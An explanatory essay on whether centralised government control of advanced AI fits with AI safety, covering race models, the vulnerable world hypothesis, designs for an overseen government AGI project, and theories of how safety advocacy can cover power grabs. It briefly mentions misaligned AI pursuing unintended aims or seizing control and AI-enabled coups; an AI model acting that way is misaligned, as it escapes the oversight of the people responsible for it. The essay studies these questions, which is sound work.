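# Centralised government power and AI safety: whether the two can be combined, and when safety becomes a pretext for seizing power

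## What is being combined, and why the combination worries people

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Many who do this work want governments to take a larger role by inspecting the most capable systems, deciding which ones companies may release, and, in some proposals, building them. Critics object that whoever controls advanced AI may soon control much else, and that safety gives would-be rulers a persuasive reason to ask for that control. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how dangerous AI is and how governments behave once they hold new powers, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

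A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold based on the computation used in training. It required developers to notify the government of plans to train any model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and to disclose their safety test results (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Much of the writing on government control is about the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task.

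That writing is mostly about two dangers, misalignment and power grabs. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A power grab is when a person or small group takes control of a state, or escapes its checks, by illegitimate means. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example in which developers train military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law, and the head of state uses it to stage a coup. Fixing misalignment would not by itself prevent this, because a system that follows instructions perfectly will also follow a usurper's. This is why *The Alignment Trap*, an essay on safety as a path to power, asks "controllable by whom, and aligned with whose values?"

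### Two views that are easy to mistake for one

The government-centralisation heuristic is the rule of thumb that control of important or dangerous matters should, by default, move to central government. People who apply it reach an answer before looking at the particulars. Centralisation means moving decisions, capabilities or information from many holders to one, with or without legal limits on that holder. Someone can apply the heuristic to banks or epidemics without having any opinion about AI.

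The safety priority is the view that preventing catastrophe from advanced AI should outweigh most other aims of AI policy, including economic growth and national advantage. People who hold this view can still disagree about who should pursue those aims.

Some people favour central control of AI without giving priority to safety, and others do the reverse. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. This proposal would centralise control but shows little concern for safety, since a race is one of the things safety researchers fear most. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes seriously the risk that misaligned AI seizes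 control. It still guesses that merging all Western development into one project would be "probably net bad", because of the power it would concentrate. It also doubts that merging would make AI much safer, since China would probably respond by speeding up. It calls the guess very uncertain, but says readers shouldn't feel sure of the opposite.

People can also favour central control without relying on the heuristic. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that fewer developers would mean fewer chances of reckless or malicious use of AGI, but that government control could also put power in bad hands and intensify the race between states. It reaches no firm conclusion, though it suggests that government control may be the best of a bad set of options. Someone who reached that view by weighing the risks could be argued out of it. Critics have most reason to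 attack the default preference for central control, because it lets people skip that weighing.

Still, the two views are easy to combine. The heuristic applies to whatever is important or dangerous, and the safety priority starts from the claim that advanced AI is both. Together, they imply that advanced AI should be under central control.

### Four things that "centralisation" runs together

Wiblin (2026) complained that the debate squeezes many separate questions onto one axis, "more government" against "less government". Wiblin, a podcast host who has called for more oversight of frontier AI for years, was answering the investor Marc Andreessen's charge that safety advocates are inconsistent about government control. "Democratisation", the opposite of centralisation, once caused similar confusion. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found companies using the word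 for four different things: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and public influence over how AI is governed. These can conflict. For example, if the public wants access to some models restricted, respecting its wishes means fewer people can build on them.

"Centralisation" and "nationalisation" also need to be broken down. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides nationalisation into custody, authority over release, control of access and final decision rights. Four questions matter most when judging safety policy.

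Forethought's paper on a single Western project is only about who builds AI. That is a separate question from how much a government regulates it, since a country could license every model strictly and still have five companies building them.

In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had already judged fit for the public. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials apparently improvising the decision among themselves. Anthropic went on building models as before, but for a while it no longer controlled when the public could use one.

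A duty to disclose test results spreads knowledge if the results are published, but concentrates it if they go only to a secret agency. In *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay on the US government's growing control over AI, Leicht expects this concentration to reinforce itself, because once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make policy, and nobody outside can check.

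Power is also less centralised if courts, legislatures or rival agencies can legally overrule whoever holds it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a single US government project is a good idea, sketches how one might be restrained from inside. A board of technical experts, with its authority fixed by Congress, would have to approve the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Such a project would fully centralise the building of models, but the power to stop it would be much less centralised.

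### The range of measures

Safety advocates disagree widely about what governments should do. The main proposals below are roughly ordered by how much power each gives a state.

1. Transparency duties oblige developers to report what they are training, how it performed in safety tests and what went wrong. The state learns things but gains no say over them.

2. Outside testing puts a model in front of someone other than its developer. A US executive order of June 2026, by The Cairo Review's account, rejected licensing but created a voluntary 30-day window in which the government may examine new frontier models before release. A tester without a veto still has some power. Leicht expects agencies that see models first to hold up the ones that alarm them simply by running the tests slowly.

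3. Licensing lets the state say no. How much power that is depends on the permitted grounds. An agency that may refuse only when a model fails a published test has much less of it than an agency that may refuse whatever it finds inappropriate.

4. Control of computing hardware reaches developers who never apply for a licence, because training a frontier model takes great numbers of specialised chips. One proposal is to build regulatory controls into the chips themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that a president might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it is disputed whether that would work in practice.

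5. A single national project makes the state the builder, and its domestic rivals stop. With them go the outsiders who had both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Forethought's researchers add that a sole project's promises to share access or respect limits would rest on policy alone, and policy is easier to go back on than competition.

6. An international body could be modest or immense. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supervises nuclear programmes independently. At the other extreme, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively rates a joint project as the most desirable feasible option, while worrying about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which considers what would follow if AGI led to a world government,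 favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares and a time limit.

The order is only rough, since an international inspectorate would hold less power than a national licensing agency. Governments may also move from weaker measures to stronger ones. The essay *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the US government will add one lever of control after another as its security concerns grow, until regulation is hard to distinguish from nationalisation. The Cairo Review describes a similar escalation, from reporting and testing to conditional permission, then to classified development and priority access for the state, with outright seizure reserved for a crisis. These are forecasts, and there is at least one counterexample in Biden's reporting duty, which ended within about fifteen months of its introduction.

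A measure's place in the list is also a poor guide to whether anyone can overrule the official who applies it. Leicht describes American developers in 2026 holding back models because the administration wanted them to, though no statute backed the request. An informal request is much harder to challenge in court than a refused licence, so a mild measure with no legal form may leave a government less constrained than a severe one with clear limits.

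### How the worry runs

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Anyone who holds the safety priority now has a reason to restrict the model that outweighs most objections, and anyone who holds the heuristic will conclude that the central government should do the restricting. A month later, someone strips the safeguards from a model that its developer had put online for free download, and the same reasoning leads to government power over publishing models. Then a foreign intelligence service tries to steal a model, and the reasoning leads to government power over data centres.

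Leicht lists a similar series of questions that a security official might ask, and calls them all fair. Leicht expects onlookers to be thankful at each question that somebody is acting, but later to regret the "centralisation of power on safety grounds" that the answers together produce.

Every argument in the sequence can be sound, yet at no point does anyone have to ask who would receive the power. This is also a common complaint about emergency powers, the extra powers a government may use in a declared emergency. The size of a danger is no evidence of whether the courts are independent or when the new powers lapse. Worse, as a model becomes more dangerous, it also becomes more attractive to people who want power. There is a very strong case for state control of a model that could cripple a country's networks, but an ambitious official would want the model for that same ability.

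Leaving AI with companies also entrusts it to recipients nobody has tested. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight of AI companies might make a power grab by a company harder and a power grab by officials easier. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists the leaders of AI projects alongside heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. It recommends more oversight of frontier developers, with technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, but also recommends that governments avoid a centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. So the worry is about handing over AI by default without testing the recipient, and it is not an objection to every public power over AI.

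### Three routes from advocacy to abuse

Critics mention pretext more than any other route. A pretext, or fig leaf, is the reason someone gives in public for a measure they want for another reason, here to gain power. For example, a president who expects to lose the next election might cite real research on AI and biological weapons when ordering every chatbot company to copy its users' conversations to the interior ministry. If the ministry employs no biologists but keeps a list of journalists, the order is probably meant to monitor journalists rather than to prevent attacks.

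Capture happens when parties who stand to gain from a sincere measure shape it or use it. In a hypothetical case, a parliament passes a licensing law in good faith after a near-disaster. The new agency lacks engineers, so it asks the two largest developers to help write the safety test. They propose the test they already run, which they honestly believe is the best one, but it needs a secure facility that only they own. Within three years they have no other competitors, and the government depends on them for its own systems.

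A milder problem is that politicians can take a warning about AI to mean something else. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay which warns that successful advocacy can be turned against its own aims, describes an example from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as calling superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind.

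The successor problem is that powers granted to a trusted government pass to later governments that may not deserve the trust. Suppose a careful administration acquires the ability to switch off any large data centre remotely. It uses this power twice in eight years, both times to stop a plainly dangerous training run, and publishes its reasons. It then loses an election to a leader who campaigned on dealing with hostile media. Without having to change the law, the new leader switches off the data centre that hosts the largest opposition newspaper. This is why Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits on military uses of AI, as a guard against a less scrupulous successor.

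Of the three routes, only the pretext needs a dishonest actor, so proof that everyone involved is sincere would rule out only that one. The two developers meant what they said about their test, and the new leader announced the plan in advance. The advocates who began it all can be blameless too. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a critique by an OpenAI employee, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, but adds that this does not make its members selfish or power-hungry.

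### Three positions

Some people still conclude that central government should control advanced AI. They think competition between private developers is the more pressing danger, and that law can limit a government better than anything can limit that competition.

Others conclude that safety advocacy mainly gives a pretext to people who want power, whatever the advocates intend. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile essay in this vein, warns about what would follow if safety groups persuaded the US government that AI is too dangerous to leave to private companies. It also argues that these groups have no mechanism for turning a slower pace into wiser decisions.

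A remaining group still prioritises safety but drops the heuristic. Leicht belongs roughly here, with proposals to divide authority among civilian agencies, Congress and independent testers. To answer the advocates of central control, this group has to show that many separate holders of authority can stop a catastrophe in time. The advocates, in turn, have to explain what would make a centralised project obey its checks and balances once it has enormous power. Forethought's researchers raised this question and had seen no plan that they thought was nearly robust enough.

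## The case for central government control on safety grounds

The argument for central control usually starts with competition. A developer that spends six more months on safety tests may lose to one that doesn't, so even cautious developers have a reason to cut corners. A government could remove that reason by imposing the same rules on everyone, or by merging the competitors into one project.

### How a race erodes safety

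*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

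A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually too wide to close by skimping on safety.

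The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, the added chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk.

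In the other two versions, each team knows its own capability, or everyone knows everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the top row, two teams choose s = 2/2 = 1 and take every precaution, while five teams choose s = 2/5. Outcomes get worse further down the table, where teams know more, which surprised the researchers. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's level of precaution depends on the size of its lead, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks.

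More competitors usually mean more danger, but adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks while strong ones are careful, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e = 1 and µ = 8, the risk is about 2.1 per cent for two teams and 1.6 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, but they don't say that a government should own the result. They also recommend building trust, which can matter just as much. In the five-team case with no information, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

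There is some sign that real companies face the same pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without falling behind a domestic rival. This is probably the best practical argument for centralising AI development, and it holds even if officials are no wiser than executives.

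The model only covers disasters, though. A team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so a single project would count as perfectly safe in the model even if its owner were a tyrant. Having fewer racers is safer in most conditions in the model, but the model doesn't measure what the winner does with an AI that works.

### The vulnerable world

Ending the race wouldn't help if a technology became so cheap that anyone could cause a catastrophe with it. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes this argument about technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

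His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Few people want to destroy a city, but even one in a million would be thousands of people worldwide. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter them all, and a government couldn't realistically confiscate all the world's glass and metal.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation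 here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He also considers dangers other than mass destruction by small groups. A weapon might give states a strong reason to strike first. Millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up to ruin, as in a much worse version of climate change. An experiment might carry a risk that nobody spots in time. He uses AI mainly as an example of bad incentives. The leading developer in a race to superintelligence might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

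Bostrom considers four general remedies and finds little promise in two of them. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing particular technologies can make sense. Changing people's motives would help much only if it worked on almost everyone. He suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction might cut the risk from small groups by only 5 or 10 per cent, since for some technologies one such person is enough.

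That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. But this policing wouldn't stop states from attacking each other, and might make them more dangerous. To prevent such attacks, he looks to a global authority that could ban destructive technologies and inspect for compliance.

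The most important step in the argument is about timing. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a black ball might come with only days of warning, for instance if a blogger explained how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon. Waiting for a black ball before accepting such powers could therefore be too late, so the system would have to exist in advance, perhaps on standby.

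Bostrom concedes that this means building "turnkey totalitarianism" and hoping that nobody uses it. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a bad ideology captured it, political progress might end permanently. As partial answers, he suggests that designers could require several independent parties to give permission before the system reveals anything, and that a carefully designed system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

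Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Even if one accepts the hypothesis, it supports only an ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, and not state power in general. But the equipment needed to stop those acts could be used against others, since a camera that can recognise someone assembling a bomb can also recognise someone printing leaflets. The hypothesis also has little bearing on who should hold the power. Bostrom accepts that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could do the job as well as a legitimate international body.

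How well the argument applies to AI depends largely on how hard dangerous systems are to make. If they need huge numbers of specialised chips, a government can watch a few data centres and leave everyone else alone. Bostrom suggests starting with such targeted measures, for example by limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. The case for watching everyone becomes serious only if small groups can build or run catastrophic systems on ordinary equipment.

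### Why elected governments should decide

If someone must hold great power over AI, one argument for choosing the state is that voters elect its leaders. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, makes this argument in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), which reports his views on the dispute that began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Luckey thinks a defence company should let elected leaders decide whom it works with. He argues that if it adds its own rules to what the law requires, its unelected executives end up controlling foreign policy.

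Luckey argues, in a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, that even if a company wants only a couple of narrow exceptions, someone has to interpret them. If a company allows autonomous weapons for defence only, someone has to decide what counts as autonomous, and whether protecting a base during an offensive counts as defence. A company that settles such questions is making military decisions, and voters who dislike those decisions can't replace its chief executive as they could a president.

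In the *Stratechery* essay, Ben Thompson agrees with Luckey but makes a harsher argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it and insists on its independence is building a rival to the state, which no state will tolerate. He concludes that the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader. Thompson is mainly predicting how states behave when they feel threatened, and his argument would apply equally to a dictatorship. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* similarly describes the dispute as a power struggle between the corporation and the nation-state.

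Neither argument requires the government to build AI itself. An elected government can decide when to use force while buying its models from five competing developers. Thompson opposes restricting AI to a few trusted parties. He expects the best defence against AI to be more AI, so he thinks freely available models are safer in the long run.

Luckey's argument also depends on laws that keep up with the technology. In his statement on the dispute, quoted by Stratechery, Amodei points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. This is legal, so obeying the law wouldn't prevent it. Thompson shares the worry about surveillance but wants new laws and stronger oversight rather than a company's veto.

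According to Angelo, Luckey believes companies should defer to the government regardless of who is in the White House. This position is consistent, because a company that obeyed only the presidents it liked would still be choosing the policy. But it relies entirely on courts, legislatures and elections to deal with a later president who might misuse the power. The argument is therefore much stronger when courts and voters can restrain the government than when it has begun to escape their control.

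### Public ownership

In 2026 some politicians and writers went further and demanded full or partial public ownership of AI companies. Ackerman's October essay, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. It cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. It also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, by Ackerman's account, regulators would step in only when a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman writes that outsiders can't see into the laboratories and have to guess whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

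That is an effective argument against taking the companies' word for anything, but a less effective one for nationalisation, because a classified government project could be just as hard to scrutinise.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a more limited measure, a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which would go into a public fund (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). Sanders estimates the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and provide hundreds of billions of dollars a year for direct payments and public services. According to Newsday, the tax would apply to any company whose annual AI sales reach $200 million, and the public would gain direct influence over corporate decisions. An independent commission would manage the fund.

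Senator Bernie Sanders wants a fairer distribution of wealth, but he also makes a safety argument. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says that Americans must have the ability to slow AI down. Owning half of the AI companies' stock might give the public that ability, but it would also give them a reason not to use it. If households receive payments that depend on the companies' profits, a commission that halts a dangerous but lucrative model will also cut those payments.

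People who otherwise have little in common support the idea of public stakes. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that Altman told Sanders he favoured public equity in AI companies, though not as much as 50 per cent. President Trump described a possible "partnership with the American public". Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not revealed how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one, and that Sanders had no official cosponsors.

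Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, objects that the plan would violate the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Somin also thinks the plan would give the government dangerous control over a vital industry, in ways similar to Trump's policies. The similarity ought to trouble supporters of either politician, because a future president of the other party could try to use the shares the government acquired for different ends.

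### Seven features for a government project

Supporters of a government project still have to explain how it would stay safe. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, studied precedents from nuclear regulation, aviation and other fields, and proposed seven features for a project under direct US government control. Most deal with accidents and loss of control over AI, but some would also restrain the people in charge.

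| Feature | How it would work | Check on the project's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Teams report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a listed danger appears. Staff can formally dissent. | Partial: staff can challenge leaders over safety |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run. Longer pauses need senior approval. | Partial: stops training, but not misuse of a finished model |
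| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve new training runs and internal uses of models. | Strong on technical safety, none on strategy |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors examine compliance, and a separate team estimates the danger. | Strong if auditors have legal access to records |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rival countries and plan for crises. | One plan covers a coup from inside |
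| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with treaties. | Indirect: could help hold the government to a treaty |
| Automated research plan | The board limits the authority and speed of AI researchers. | Little: mainly restrains AI systems |

The board would have the most power. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing it much like the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, the AI board could refuse to let the project proceed. Before each major stage, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

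The dissent channel and the auditors may matter more against abuse by leaders. An employee could object anonymously through a representative, and a panel from outside the employee's chain of command would have to resolve the dispute. Government inspectors general already have legal powers to see agency records, issue subpoenas and investigate whistleblowers' reports, and the project could have its own inspector general. But no one has tested whether existing law protects people who use dissent channels. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which might not include an order to spy on the opposition.

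Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately confines the board to technical safety to keep it from becoming too powerful, and leaves strategic uses of AI to the wider government. This is the proposal's biggest gap, because a model that reliably helps a president track down critics could pass every safety test. The contingency plan for a coup may call for emergency shutdowns or military intervention, which assumes that the plotters don't control the military. Hastings-Woodhouse says the risks of concentrated power need serious attention, but leaves them outside the proposal's scope.

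Hastings-Woodhouse also expects that following the rules would mean pausing, because nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A government that had set up the project to beat China would be under great pressure to relax the rules.

### Governments race too

Merging a country's companies doesn't end the race if other countries have their own projects. The model from *Racing to the Precipice* applies equally to companies and states, so it can be used to compare the race before and after a merger. If µ is 2 and everyone knows everyone's capability, five companies with a moderate enmity of 0.4 run a 39 per cent risk of disaster, while two states with an enmity of 1 run a 42 per cent risk. The values are only illustrative, but they show how greater hostility can cancel the benefit of having fewer racers.

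Forethought's researchers raise a similar worry when they predict that China would speed up in response to a single Western project. The history of the atomic bomb gives this worry some support. Bostrom recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard, with Albert Einstein's help, warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, and the government responded by trying to build them as fast as possible. Many of the scientists later favoured international control, but by then they had little say. Bostrom also imagines that calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of the first test igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten years. He thinks the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

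Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* started an argument about whether governments have better incentives than companies. One commenter took Tabarrok's objection to be that governments only care about what happens within their borders and terms of office, and asked why anyone would prefer companies, which care about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok replied that owners do look ahead. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. The comparison works for gradual damage but not for catastrophes, because a company's shareholders can lose no more than their shares, however many people its product kills. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but doubts that governments can be relied on to improve them.

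Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that supporters of regulation already know it often fails, but want to try because they think a world without it is even more likely to end badly. He compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but still makes sense for a patient who will probably die without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted this way of arguing. He borrowed a reply from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who said that if people think everything is doomed, their best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case nobody should want them taking big risks on their own. Ngo saw a significant chance that the strictest proposals would cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments proved worse than companies at controlling AI.

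The case for central control depends on the estimated risk of catastrophe and on the measures proposed. Someone who puts the risk at 80 per cent will accept dangerous measures, but they are much harder to justify at 10 per cent. Kokotajlo wanted specific measures rather than regulation in general, and at one point he thought companies would most likely capture regulation. His minimum proposal was to make developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. His maximum was a single United Nations project in which a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run.

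The minimum proposal's public reports would make it harder for a government or company to seize power in secret, but they would also show hostile competitors exactly how close they are to each other. In the race model, two evenly matched teams take the greatest risks when they know this. A joint project avoids the problem by making the rivals members, if they will join.

Supporters of central control can also reply that governments, unlike companies, can respond to a race by signing treaties and inspecting each other. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the US project to be ready to pause, tell China why, provide evidence of the danger and seek an agreement. The project's intelligence analysts would work separately from its developers, who might otherwise exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. There is a precedent from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways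 of monitoring nuclear explosions while still competing to build weapons.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, because a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace like enriched uranium. Controls built into chips might solve this, but could take years to develop. Bostrom points out that decades of negotiation during and after the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, although everyone understood the danger. If negotiation fails, his argument allows one superpower to become strong enough to impose safety on everyone else. Its rivals may try to stop it first. Hastings-Woodhouse advises the American project to prepare for threats of nuclear strikes from any state that thinks the project is about to gain a decisive advantage.

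## The case that safety advocacy gives cover to those who want power

Central control makes people safer only if those who receive the power use it for safety. Critics doubt they will, and two older theories help explain why. One, from an American economist, explains how people with good motives help others profit. The other, from international relations scholars in Copenhagen, explains how governments win permission to set aside the ordinary rules.

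### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, he recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The industries surprised him more, because they did not always oppose the costly rules that applied to them, and some feared he would get rid of those rules.

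His explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. Regulators are content too, because a simple ban is easy to administer.

Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* stated more precisely that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. The Baptists give politicians a public justification, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. Neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. The Baptists also watch for breaches of the law, so the bootleggers don't have to.

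Bootleggers care most about the details of a regulation. They would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because it would hurt their sales, though Baptists might. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers (devices that clean a power station's smoke) at every new coal-fired plant, even one that burned cleaner coal. Producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States welcomed the requirement, and so did most environmental groups. It did not benefit western miners of low-sulphur coal or, in some cases, people who wanted clean air.

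Sometimes the Baptists do get what they want. In the early 1990s courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but the price of lumber soared after the federal closures, and the company's earnings for one quarter rose by 81 per cent. Weyerhaeuser even hired biologists to look for more owl habitat outside its own land. The owls still got their forest, so a company's profit from a rule doesn't show that the rule fails.

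Yandle lists some clues that bootleggers are at work, such as rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result and rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms. An AI law would fit the pattern if it made every developer use one company's patented safety test or exempted models already on sale. A law that set a published limit on dangerous answers and let developers meet it however they liked would be harder to exploit.

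The theory needs some adjustment to cover people who want power instead of money. A bootlegger gains from the restriction itself, whereas an ambitious official gains from being able to choose whom to restrict. The signs of a law that serves such an official are therefore vague grounds for action, no right of appeal and no end date. Safety advocates may also be worse at noticing this kind of abuse. Baptists will complain if the sheriff lets an illegal bar stay open, but they may not mind if he raids only his political opponents' bars.

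### Naming a threat to survival

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise. A state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

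Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the process needs an actor with some authority, something people think has a right to survive, and an audience. Suppose a minister announces that the next frontier model threatens the nation's survival and that the government must take over the company's data centres tonight, without waiting for a court. The book calls this a securitising move, which succeeds if the relevant audience, which might be the public, parliament or the army, accepts both the threat and the remedy.

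The book distinguishes this from ordinary politics, in which people argue about an issue in public and settle it under the usual rules. By that standard, a campaign for a law on publishing test results doesn't securitise AI, even if the campaigners believe AI could kill everyone. Their warnings might still make a minister's later announcement more convincing.

Wæver also describes something very like the government-centralisation heuristic. He writes that talking about a problem in terms of security "evokes an image of threat-defense, allocating to the state an important role". Describing a problem this way settles who should act before anyone has compared the alternatives.

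Wæver worried mainly about treating the environment as a security issue. Campaigners liked the phrase "environmental security" because it signalled urgency and mobilised people. Wæver thought it a poor fit, partly because security has traditionally meant defence against an opponent who wants to impose his will, while environmental damage is mostly unintentional. AI fits the traditional meaning better, because its dangers include terrorists, rival states and, if the worst fears about misalignment are right, AI systems with hostile aims.

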